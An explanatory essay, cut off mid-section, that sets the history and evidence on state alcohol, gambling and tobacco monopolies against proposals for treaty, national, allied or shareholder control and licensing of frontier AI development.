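# State monopolies on alcohol, gambling and tobacco, and what they suggest about public monopoly control of frontier AI

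## What is a state retail monopoly, and why did governments create them?

In a state retail monopoly, only a government body or a government-owned company may sell a product to consumers. Governments have run such monopolies for centuries, mostly over tobacco, alcohol, opium and gambling, which people will buy for far more than they cost to make and which harm some of the buyers. The question here is what their record suggests about proposals to make a government, or a group of governments, the only developer or the only supplier of the most capable AI systems.

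The word "monopoly" covers several arrangements. The sociologist Robin Room (2021) notes in *alcohol monopolies* that a state can reserve to itself the production of alcohol, its import and wholesale trade, its retail sale, or any combination of these, and can do so for all drinks or only for strong ones. Retail sale includes both drinks served on the premises and bottles sold to take away.

Governments' motives also vary, but the main ones have been raising revenue and reducing harm. *Linking Science to Policy* describes a fifteen-country project, begun in 1986, on state alcohol monopolies. The monopolies' purposes included curbing private profit, raising revenue, protecting domestic industry, promoting exports, safeguarding quality and reducing drinking problems.

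### Monopolies for revenue

A fiscal monopoly is a state monopoly run mainly to raise money. The Spanish crown set one up for tobacco in 1636, and France, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and Japan followed, according to *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025), an investigation by the health newsroom The Examination. A state without an income tax or a general sales tax had trouble collecting money from its subjects, but it could control a product that many of them bought. The encyclopedia entry *Tobacco Monopoly* puts the Spanish monopoly's yield at almost one-third of the country's domestic public revenue. In Mexico the state eventually ran the whole chain, from growing the leaf to its own factories and licensed shops, while in Cuba and Venezuela it managed only the leaf sent to Spain for processing.

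Officials often did none of the selling themselves. They sold the franchise to the highest bidder, a practice called tax farming, as Room explains in the Points interview *The Monopoly Option*.

In Russia the state controlled the taverns, or kabaks, and drew a major part of its income from them. The World Health Organization's European office reports in *Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025) that when Tsar Nicholas II banned alcohol sales in 1914 as a wartime measure, people turned to illegal and homemade alcohol and the treasury lost a substantial sum. In 1923 the Soviet government introduced a state monopoly on both production and sale, which lasted until the Soviet Union ended.

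In eighteenth-century Sweden, the crown sought control of the supply of spirits through a fiscal monopoly and used the control it had to sell more. *In Sweden we have a System* (Rask, 2025), a legal history from Lund University, describes how King Gustav III banned home distilling in 1772, made spirits a crown privilege in 1775 and began deliveries from a crown distillery in Stockholm the next year. After three years the venture had paid off its building costs and showed a surplus of half a million riksdaler. To sell the spirits, the crown had organised more than 3,000 official taverns and cellars under signs with the national arms. Stockholm had about 700 taverns for some 70,000 people, or ten per thousand, while in 2024 Stockholm county had about two permanent serving licences per thousand people over fifteen. Farmers went on distilling illegally, and officials searched their houses and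 seized their stills. By 1787 the danger of revolt was serious enough that the king legalised home distilling again.

### Disinterested management

By 1853 Sweden had over 33,000 distilleries, most of them on farms. Two laws of 1855 restricted both the production and sale of spirits. High fees and short distilling seasons forced small distilleries to close, and by 1861 only 590 were left. Sellers now needed permits, which local authorities could veto. A town could also give its spirits trade to a single company instead of auctioning licences as usual. Falun and Jönköping already had such companies, but the one Gothenburg founded in 1865 became the model, and the arrangement was named after the city.

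Its principle is disinterested management, which means that whoever sells a harmful product should gain nothing from selling more of it. The Gothenburg system applied this to owners and staff. Shareholders received ordinary interest on their capital, which an 1895 law capped at 5 per cent, and the rest of the profit went to public purposes. *The Temperance Movement* (Blomquist and von Koch, 1904) reports that publicans earned commission on food and soft drinks but none on spirits. A company lost nothing by selling less, and many companies left part of their licences unused. According to the same work, permanent licences in Swedish towns fell from 216 to 80 per 100,000 inhabitants between 1870 and 1900.

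In practice, the principle was not fully followed. Companies could transfer licences to private traders, who had an interest in turnover. The profits were at first reserved for workers' welfare beyond what a town already had to provide, but they soon went into general town funds, which gave the town itself a financial stake in the trade.

Controlling bars also did little to limit takeaway sales. The 1914 handbook *Sweden* credits the system with an almost universal improvement in public houses, but says that drinkers who met limits there bought spirits to take away, which increased drunkenness at home and in the streets. Some sellers responded by refusing to sell to known drunkards, and this practice led to blacklists.

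The physician Ivan Bratt thought the problem was abuse rather than drinking in general, and he proposed a more systematic scheme in which the right to buy depended on a personal permit. From 1914 in Stockholm, and from 1916 across the country, Swedes needed a ration book in which the shop entered every purchase. Under the rules Rask lists, applicants normally had to be 25, and no one could buy more than four litres of spirits a month, later three. A married woman got no book if her husband had one. People could lose theirs for drunkenness, unpaid taxes or being on poor relief. Temperance campaigners disliked the scheme because it stood in the way of a full ban, which voters narrowly rejected in 1922.

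Sweden's parliament abolished the alcohol ration book in 1955. A government committee had concluded that the book tempted people to buy their whole ration even when they didn't want it, and people without a book of their own committed about three-quarters of drunkenness offences. One national company, Systembolaget, replaced the 41 regional ones, and nearly everyone over 21 could buy alcohol freely.

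Elsewhere the monopoly usually followed a ban. Finland, Iceland and Norway all tried prohibition, ran into smuggling and illegal distilling, and replaced it with state sales. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell and colleagues, 2018) notes that North American governments set up their monopolies in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly after repealing prohibition. By the middle of the twentieth century, the typical monopoly sold bottles to take home and no longer ran bars.

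### The monopolies that exist today

The Nordic alcohol stores are the best-documented examples. The figures below come from WHO and refer to 2022 or 2023, except for Finland's strength limit, which dates from June 2024.

| Place | Company | Exclusive right to sell drinks | Shops | Share of recorded alcohol sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Systembolaget | above 3.5% alcohol | 452 | 83% |
| Iceland | Vínbúðin | above 2.25% | 50 | 68% |
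| Norway | Vinmonopolet | above 4.7% | 348 | 50% |
| Finland | Alko | above 8% (5.5% if made with spirits) | 372 | 39% |
| Faroe Islands | Rúsdrekkasøla Landsins | above 2.8% | 6 | no data |

So a state retail monopoly can sell well under half of a country's alcohol. Finland's 39 per cent share dates from before grocers could stock fermented drinks of up to 8 per cent, and the share today is presumably lower. The Nordic monopolies have also given up other stages of the trade. Sweden had five alcohol monopolies when it applied to the European Union and kept only the retail one. That monopoly is no longer complete, because small Swedish producers may now sell to paying visitors on their own premises. WHO reported in February 2025 that a court case was also challenging Systembolaget's exclusive right to sell online.

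Stockwell and colleagues counted seventeen US states, called control states, that ran the wholesale trade in spirits, wine or both. Thirteen of them also ran retail sales. Twelve of Canada's thirteen provinces and territories had retail monopolies, though several provinces were allowing private shops and even grocers to sell alcohol.

Gambling has a different history. Many countries restricted or banned it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and it became a large legal business only from the 1960s (Room, 2025, *Attractive but Harmful Commodities*). Norsk Tipping in Norway and Veikkaus in Finland are state-owned companies with exclusive rights to most legal games. They run the games as well as sell them, and they can take bets without a shop, unlike a monopoly that sells bottles of alcohol.

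State ownership is common in the tobacco industry, but state retail monopolies are much less common. The Examination counts at least eighteen governments that own some part of a tobacco company. China comes closest to the old model, with a state monopoly that controls the domestic market and makes nearly half of the world's cigarettes. The Tobacco Authority of Thailand, which descends from the Thailand Tobacco Monopoly, now shares its market with Philip Morris International. Japan's government has a shareholding rather than a retail monopoly. It owns a little over a third of Japan Tobacco International, which competes with private rivals in about 130 countries.

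### What a monopoly can control

WHO describes three ways to govern an alcohol market: ban it, license private sellers, or have the state do the selling. A licensing law can reach some of the same levers, but a state that runs the shops holds all of these directly:

- The number of outlets. Private sellers open wherever there is custom, while a monopoly decides how many shops an area gets. Sweden's 452 serve 10.5 million people.
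- Hours and days of sale. Competing shops stay open longer because their rivals do. Systembolaget shuts at three on Saturdays and does not open on Sundays.
- Price. The tax authorities collect alcohol tax separately, but the monopoly sets the shelf price, and it can refuse discounts or fix a floor below which nothing sells.
- Range and display. Nordic stores keep bottles away from the checkout to discourage impulse buying. In gambling the product itself can change: Norway banned electronic gaming machines in 2006 and three years later brought in machines designed to cause fewer problems, as *Cannabis Legalization in Canada* recounts.
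- Promotion. A sole seller has no rival to advertise against, and the Nordic stores run no sales promotions.
- Checks on age and intoxication. Staff on a steady public wage have little reason to serve a teenager or a drunk.

In *Government alcohol monopolies as instruments for public health and welfare*, an essay for the Finnish prevention organisation EHYT, Room adds that a monopoly takes the place of private firms that would lobby to loosen the rules.

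A monopoly with these powers won't necessarily restrict consumption. Gustav III had most of them and used them to encourage drinking. Room therefore insists on a written health mandate and warns that a monopoly under a finance ministry is less likely to put health first. His warning is reasonable, but there are exceptions. WHO lists the Swedish and Icelandic monopolies under finance ministries and still counts both as putting harm reduction ahead of profit.

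### Total consumption theory

Apart from the checks at the till, these measures affect every customer, not just those who drink too much, which is the opposite of what Bratt intended. The case for them rests on total consumption theory, the claim that the number of heavy users in a population rises and falls with its average consumption. The Swedish parliament based its alcohol policy on this theory in 1977, and the WHO later adopted it.

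The theory goes back to the French demographer Sully Ledermann, who found that regions of France with high average consumption also had high death rates from liver cirrhosis. In *Alcool, Alcoolisme, Alcoolisation* he went much further. He argued that the amount people drink in a year follows a lognormal curve, with a single hump and a long tail of heavy drinkers to the right. Any two populations with the same average would then have the same share of heavy drinkers.

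A lognormal curve is defined by two numbers, its centre and its spread, so the claim holds only if the spread stays fixed or changes in step with the average. If the spread is fixed at 1 on the scale of natural logarithms, and average consumption doubles from 5 to 10 litres of pure alcohol a year, the share of people drinking more than 30 litres rises from about 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. These figures are calculated rather than observed, but this faster growth in heavy drinking is why public-health researchers care about small changes in how much everybody drinks.

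Later researchers accepted a weaker claim than Ledermann's law. *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research* summarises the work of Ole-Jørgen Skog, who found that when total consumption changes, light and heavy drinkers tend to change their drinking in the same direction, though groups sometimes diverge. He also found no clear line separating alcoholics from other drinkers.

*Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities* takes a serious objection from an earlier critic, Duffy. Heavy drinkers account for so much of total consumption that a country with more of them will have a higher average, whether or not the average influences anyone. The premise is right: EHYT attributes more than half of all alcohol consumed to the heaviest 15 per cent of drinkers. Rossow and Mäkelä (2021), in *Public Health Thinking Around Alcohol-Related Harm*, reviewed a large literature and found close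 associations between average consumption and many sorts of harm, but those associations would also appear if Duffy were right. A better test is to find a case where something external, such as a new law, changed the supply for everybody, and check whether heavy drinking and harm changed with it.

### Why the evidence comes from changes of regime

Researchers call such a case a natural experiment, meaning a change in law or circumstance that lets them compare outcomes much as they would in a designed experiment. Comparing monopoly countries with other countries is a poor substitute, because the Nordic monopolies operate alongside high taxes and advertising limits, in places that once had strong temperance movements, and any of these could explain a difference in drinking. When a single place changes who may sell alcohol, most of those conditions stay roughly the same. Researchers can then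 compare sales before and after the change, and compare the drinks that private shops may now sell with those still reserved to the state.

Most of the opportunities to study the monopolies' effects came when governments weakened or abolished many of them in the late twentieth century. Room remarks in Points that, ironically, the best evidence for monopolies comes from their decline. The most comprehensive review that WHO cites covers twelve privatisations in North America and Europe. Sales of the privatised drinks generally rose afterwards.

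The review covered those twelve removals but only one re-monopolisation, in Sweden, so it offers much more evidence about ending a monopoly than about starting one. Privatisation also tends to change outlets, hours, product range and advertising all at once, so a jump in sales afterwards could be due to any or all of them.

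## What has been proposed for public or consortium control of frontier AI?

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he knew of no publicly disclosed frontier project run by a national government or an international organisation. AI therefore offers no natural experiment like those in alcohol law, so a comparison has to begin with proposals. These range from a worldwide ban on private training to a government shareholding, and people use "nationalise" to mean quite different things within that range.

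### What a public body could reserve to itself

To train an AI model, a company runs text and other data through a data centre full of specialised chips for months. This process adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its parameters or weights. The company then deploys the model, meaning it gives users access to it. Usually it keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. It can also publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can download and run.

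A development monopoly allows only one public or consortium body to train frontier AI, while a deployment monopoly allows only one such body to give users access to it. A consortium is a body that several governments, or governments and firms, own or govern jointly. A state can have one kind of monopoly without the other, just as it can reserve either the production or the sale of alcohol. Systembolaget, for example, is a monopoly retailer of drinks that others make. A public AI laboratory could do the reverse and let private firms sell access to the models it trains.

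Other arrangements leave the market open to competing firms. A government can take an equity stake, which makes it part owner of a company that still competes. A public option is a public service offered alongside private ones. Under licensing, any firm that meets the rules may operate, and a regulator can stop those that don't.

### A worldwide monopoly by treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Members of a treaty would jointly support a highly secure facility, which would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want to stop other developers before training starts because they think a system could become dangerous during training, before the finished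 model can be tested.

Hausenloy and colleagues separate permitted from forbidden work by the amount of computation, and suggest a cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) per training run. That cap was already low in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

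Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above the cap, and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs little new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That is convincing for developers that rent their computers, but less so for a company like Alphabet, which owns data centres and trains frontier models, and so would be policing itself unless inspectors came in. Countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines.

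A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), sorts AI development into three tiers, with a monopoly at the top, licensing in the middle and an open market at the bottom. Only MAGIC may train systems above the cap. Companies may train systems in a band below it if they first give evidence that each system is safe, under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it has certified. Anything smaller is free of MAGIC's rules.

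MAGIC would not have a monopoly on deployment. It would first share scientific results from narrow systems among its members, and member states could use any safe general-purpose systems it built later. Miotti also proposes an emergency "kill switch" that would let regulators halt training anywhere or withdraw a model already in use, and they would rehearse this in regular drills. The authorities could therefore veto deployment without being the only supplier.

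Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then build a treaty on those bans. They acknowledge a tension between wide membership and secrecy, and propose opening the ban to many countries while keeping the research group small.

MAGIC's ban and its laboratory would start together, whereas in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) the limit comes first. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have already agreed a ceiling on training computation, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. One possible condition, taken from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, is the creation of a joint, globally monitored development project. Everyone outside the project would stay under the old ceiling, so the project would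 have a monopoly on development above it. Models under the ceiling would still improve through better data and algorithms.

Finke rates this condition high on verifiability, because it is easy to tell whether a project exists, and medium on how accurately it tracks the danger. It scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. It also creates a bargaining problem, because any country the treaty names as a required participant can keep the limit in force by staying away. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement could be extended by two years, and parties could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

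Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, propose an option they call International Monopoly, in which one international body would hold the resources needed to develop the most powerful AI. It would operate under rules agreed between states, and those rules would govern how all nations share in the benefits. The body might control the supply chain for advanced chips and keep training techniques secret. Writing code and analysing data could remain spread around the world, as long as nobody could build the most powerful AI without the monopoly.

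The model for an international monopoly on frontier AI is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, a US government plan to put all uranium and thorium, including the mines, under an international authority. The report concluded that inspection alone could never make states secure, because inspectors would have to separate innocent nuclear work from dangerous work inside rival countries. The plan failed, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues apply its argument to AI. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to monitor what countries do with their chips, whereas under a monopoly countries would have too few chips to matter, and inspectors would only need to know where the chips are. However, countries would lose sovereignty, and a powerful state might take over the international body and shut others out.

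Both the cap and the chip monopoly work only while frontier AI needs a lot of computation. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a given computer vision model halves every six months. At that rate, it would fall to one sixty-fourth in three years, and a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to fall with it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC would have to keep lowering its threshold. Each reduction would extend the ban to more developers, including more small ones.

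Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider four options workable for governing military AI: an international monopoly, a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons, verified limits on development, and dominance by a single power whose lead is too large for others to close. They judge it too soon to say which of the first three is most feasible.

### One country, or a group of allies

In a single national project, one government would own the laboratory developing frontier AI and decide who could use its models. This is usually called a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and Bostrom associates it with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The government would have a monopoly at home only if it also barred private companies from frontier training. It would have no authority over foreign rivals and could only slow them through measures such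 as export controls on chips.

Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and the government has had little practice at running nationalised companies for decades. The precedent of the Manhattan Project also worries people who care about democratic control. Bostrom recalls that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the project until President Roosevelt died.

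Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Candidates include Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments share the cost in tiers and a private contractor builds the aircraft, but admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The American government would probably make the final decisions. Allies and companies would be notified or consulted, and could leave.

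The partnership would start with a pilot and become exclusive only late and gradually. In the pilot, it would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster of them and train one frontier model. If that went well, it would do the same with each new generation of chips and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects in the member countries. Private training would not be banned, but manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or for a period only to the partnership, which could pass them on once it had finished training. A company that stayed outside could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's own. Belfield thinks the number of frontier projects might fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. China would not be invited, and existing chip controls would continue to hold it back.

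Belfield suggests two ways to give people access to the finished model. The partnership could serve all users from its own computers, which would give it a monopoly on deploying its frontier model. This is the closest equivalent in these proposals to a state liquor store. Alternatively, the partnership could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies and public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access. This is much like the system in American states that run the wholesale trade in spirits but leave the shops to private owners.

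Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project ranks first on security against theft, and the private project ranks first on feasibility. Belfield bases these rankings on judgement, without measurements, and presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

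### A private company in the monopolist's place

Bostrom offers Open Global Investment as an alternative to all of these. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments and the citizens of rival powers, perhaps capped at 20 per cent for any one country. Governments would regulate the companies and could stop them from deploying a dangerous product or developing a more advanced one. In return, the host government would promise not to seize the companies. A company could make that promise believable by placing some of its data centres abroad, or by giving several countries cryptographic keys that together could switch off its American ones.

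The version with many companies is close to the present arrangement and gives no company exclusive rights. In the version with one company, the government would help it get ahead through subsidies, restrictions on competitors' chips and an antitrust waiver that let it buy its rivals. The government could also require a licence for AGI projects and grant only one. This would be a privately owned monopoly on development. Bostrom does not favour either version.

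The single-company version looks a little like the Gothenburg system, but without disinterested management. Bostrom expects the AI company to be driven largely by profit, and his proposal relies on that profit to attract investors who will defend the company against confiscation.

Part of Bostrom's case is that wide shareholding is fairer than national ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The comparison treats a citizen's vote and an investor's share as the same kind of thing, which is disputable, but it shows that a project owned by the American public would belong to only 4 per cent of the world's population.

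Bostrom also points out that founding a joint project doesn't eliminate rivals. Intelsat, a consortium of governments that ran communications satellites, gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. The Soviet Union and its allies built a competing system, and several other countries launched their own satellites. An AI project modelled on Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN or the Manhattan Project would need a separate agreement or some form of pressure to become a world monopoly, and so would the company Bostrom proposes.

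### Public ownership without exclusivity

During 2026 the American debate turned to existing companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because their models are costly to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. They propose that if investors abandon the companies, the government should take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

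Historically, states tended to monopolise a trade because it made money, whereas Schneier and Sanders would have the government step in because frontier AI doesn't. They also don't ask for exclusivity, so their plan is for a large public option rather than a monopoly. Employees who disliked civil-service pay could leave for any remaining private laboratories, and nothing in the plan would stop Chinese developers or the publishers of open-weight models.

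The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left with its present owners. After some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Belfield describes the Act as a way to make companies fill government orders before any others, and Bostrom adds that it can force them to disclose what their technology can do. Neither power transfers ownership, so confiscation would probably need a new law. To create a monopoly, the government would also have to bar people from founding new AI companies.

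Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed partial public ownership. According to his office's June 2026 press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest American AI companies, payable in stock. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public owned a share of the AI business. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmful and push for better ones. A yearly dividend of 5 per cent would pay each American a little over $1,000. According to the release, the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the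 fund would still lose half of whatever they lost, even though it would have paid nothing for its shares.

A stake of this size would not create a monopoly, because the companies would go on training models, selling access and competing with one another, and new firms could enter. The government would gain votes and income, but no power to decide how many suppliers there are, which is the first thing a state alcohol monopoly decides. Japan's government is in a similar position with its shares in Japan Tobacco International. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, though, the bill's commission would hold half of every large American developer, and could in principle vote for all of them to slow down at once. Smaller companies and foreign ones would be free to carry on.

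Commentators don't always distinguish between different forms of government ownership and control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) has "nationalize" in its title, but it criticises Republicans for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private firms. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects both central management and government ownership, grouping them together as demands that come up with every major new technology.

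### Licensing and pacing

The main alternative to all these forms of public ownership is a law that leaves the companies privately owned but restricts what they may do. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of one of those companies, Anthropic. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) said that earlier measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were not enough. He wanted compulsory tests for four dangers, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026): cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research.

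The plan grew in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law built on five principles:

- Risk assessment. Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
- Testing and auditing. Outsiders would check the models and the companies' claims about them.
- Embedded evaluators. Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
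- Speed limits. These are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no people involved.
- Pacing the frontier. Government and industry would together govern how fast the most advanced models progress.

Amodei opposes a pause because he considers it infeasible, believes authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and expects AI to bring great benefits. The proposed law would bind every frontier company under American jurisdiction, including Anthropic. For China, he recommends safety talks and continued export controls. Anthropic has already begun working voluntarily with embedded evaluators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside the company.

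People disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the government steps in. Ackerman describes a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which regulators would block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman sees this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a product in advance doesn't excuse harm below it, but every licensing scheme has to set such a threshold somewhere.

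Belfield describes in more detail how licensing might develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and in time might need approval before starting. Regulators could inspect data centres and decide whether a finished model may be released. A company that refused to cooperate would not be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Belfield's rules would come before the allied partnership and continue alongside it, so a country could adopt licensing now and still move to a monopoly later.

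### The proposals side by side

The table runs from public to private ownership. "Open" means that any company may take part, subject to whatever other laws apply.

| Proposal | Owner | Training frontier models | Giving users access | How rivals would be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty members | Exclusive worldwide | Open, with an emergency power to withdraw models | Cap on computation, enforced through cloud companies and chip export controls |
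| International Monopoly | An international body | Exclusive worldwide | Left open | Control of the advanced chip supply |
| Joint project as a condition for relaxing a limit | Participating states | Exclusive above the limit | Open for models under the limit | The limit stays in force for everyone else |
| Single national project | One government | Exclusive at home only if private firms are shut out | The government decides | Domestic law; chip export controls abroad |
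| Expropriation | US government | Exclusive only with a further rule | Exclusive only with a further rule | Seizure of existing companies |
| Nationalising failed labs | US government, with local or regional computing utilities | Open | Open | They would not be |
| US-led allied partnership | US, allied governments and companies | Close to exclusive among members, in a late phase | The partnership alone, or licensed bodies in each country | First or sole right to buy the newest chips |
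| Senator Sanders's bill | Half public, half private | Open | Open | They would not be |
| Open Global Investment, one company | Shareholders worldwide | Exclusive if the government licenses only one | The company, under government rules | Licences, mergers and chip restrictions |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | Shareholders worldwide | Open | Open | They would not be |
| Licensing and pacing law | Private | Open to companies that comply | Open to models that pass | Regulators can block a company or model that fails |

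## Did alcohol monopolies reduce drinking and harm?

When governments have let private shops sell drinks that only the state used to sell, people have usually bought more of those drinks. The effect on illness, car crashes and deaths is less clear, because few studies measured these harms and some of those that did found no change or a decrease.

### Twelve privatisations

The review of twelve privatisations that WHO cites is *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012), by a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It covers 17 studies of the privatisations, which took place between 1950 and 2000 in seven American states, two Canadian provinces and Finland. The American states privatised sales of wine or spirits, since private shops there already sold beer, while Finland privatised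 sales of some beer. Sales per person of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4 per cent, and sales of other drinks fell by a median of 2.2 per cent.

Wherever a study allowed it, Hahn and colleagues compared the place that privatised with a place that did not:

effect = [(I after ÷ C after) ÷ (I before ÷ C before) − 1] × 100%

Here I is sales per person in the place that privatised, and C is sales per person in the comparison place. Suppose a state's wine sales rise from 2 litres per person before privatisation to 3 litres afterwards, while sales next door rise from 2 litres to 2.2. The state's sales have grown by 50 per cent, but the formula gives 36 per cent because it adjusts for the growth next door. For studies with no comparison place, Hahn and colleagues could only use the simple percentage change, which counts any existing trend as an effect of privatisation. They also used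 the last figure that each study reported, which might come from one year after privatisation or several years after.

Sales increases after privatisation varied widely around the median of 44 per cent. The middle half ran from 4.5 to 122.5 per cent, and *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* gives a full range of zero to 305 per cent. A government that privatises should expect higher sales, but the median is a poor forecast of how much they will rise.

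The 44.4 per cent rise covers only the privatised drink, not all alcohol. In a hypothetical state where wine made up 15 per cent of all alcohol sold, a 44.4 per cent rise in wine and a 2.2 per cent fall in everything else would raise the total by about 5 per cent. If the privatised drink made up half of all alcohol sold, the total would rise by about 21 per cent. Privatising a drink with a large share of alcohol sales can therefore matter far more than privatising one with a small share.

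Most of the studies reported higher prices after privatisation, perhaps because many small shops cost more to run than a few large ones. Higher prices ought to reduce sales, so the extra shops, longer hours, wider choice and advertising must have more than offset this effect. Shoppers may also not have noticed the increases. After Iowa privatised spirits, only 37.4 per cent of people who had bought liquor in the past month realised that the price had risen.

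### The dispute over Iowa

Iowa let private shops sell wine in 1985 and spirits in 1987. Two pairs of researchers studied the effects and reached nearly opposite conclusions, which Hahn and colleagues compare.

| Change in sales | Wagenaar and Holder | Mulford and Fitzgerald |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, after 1985 | +93.0% (69.3 to 120.2) | +0.5% (−6.8 to 8.3) |
| Spirits, after 1987 | +9.5% (3.5 to 15.9) | +0.7% (−1.9 to 3.4) |

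The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and those for wine don't come close to overlapping. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the teams' results differed because they used different statistical models, covered different periods and counted different drinks. Wagenaar and Holder included wine coolers, which are sweet ready-mixed drinks made with wine. If coolers were becoming popular anyway, counting them would overstate the new law's effect. But coolers are still alcoholic drinks, so leaving them out could hide a real increase.

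The two pairs of researchers disagree mainly about whether the increase in sales lasted. Both found that sales jumped at first, but Mulford and Fitzgerald found that the jump faded after about three years. Wagenaar and Holder's figure for wine covers the first 44 months, and both pairs agree that sales were high for most of that period.

Where teams disagreed about the same event, Hahn and colleagues averaged their results before calculating the median. For Iowa, averaging 93 and 0.5 per cent gives about 47 per cent, which is close to neither estimate. A large permanent effect and a brief spike would call for quite different policies, and we can't tell from the Iowa studies which occurred.

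### Beer in Finland and Sweden

In 1969 Finland allowed grocers to sell medium-strength beer. Alcohol consumption per person rose by nearly 50 per cent in two years, according to *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems* (Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023).

The Finnish researcher Pia Mäkelä analysed a survey that questioned the same people before the law changed and again the following year. It is the only study in Hahn and colleagues' review that tracked individual drinkers rather than sales. On average, people drank 1.7 litres more pure alcohol a year, and medium-strength beer accounted for 86 per cent of the increase. So people mostly added the new beer to what they already drank.

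Drinking rose among people at every level of consumption, as total consumption theory predicts. Even people who had drunk nothing in the month before the first interview drank more at the second. The largest increase was among people who had started at roughly half a litre to two litres of pure alcohol a year, which is very little. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since someone who happens to report an unusually dry spell in one survey is likely to report more drinking in the next, even if the law stays the same. The study had no comparison group in a country that kept its beer law, so it could not measure how much of the increase came from this effect.

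Sweden made the opposite change in 1977, when it took medium-strength beer back into the monopoly. The number of outlets selling it fell from 11,550 to 300. Researchers compared hospital admissions for four age groups in the four years before the change with those in the four years after.

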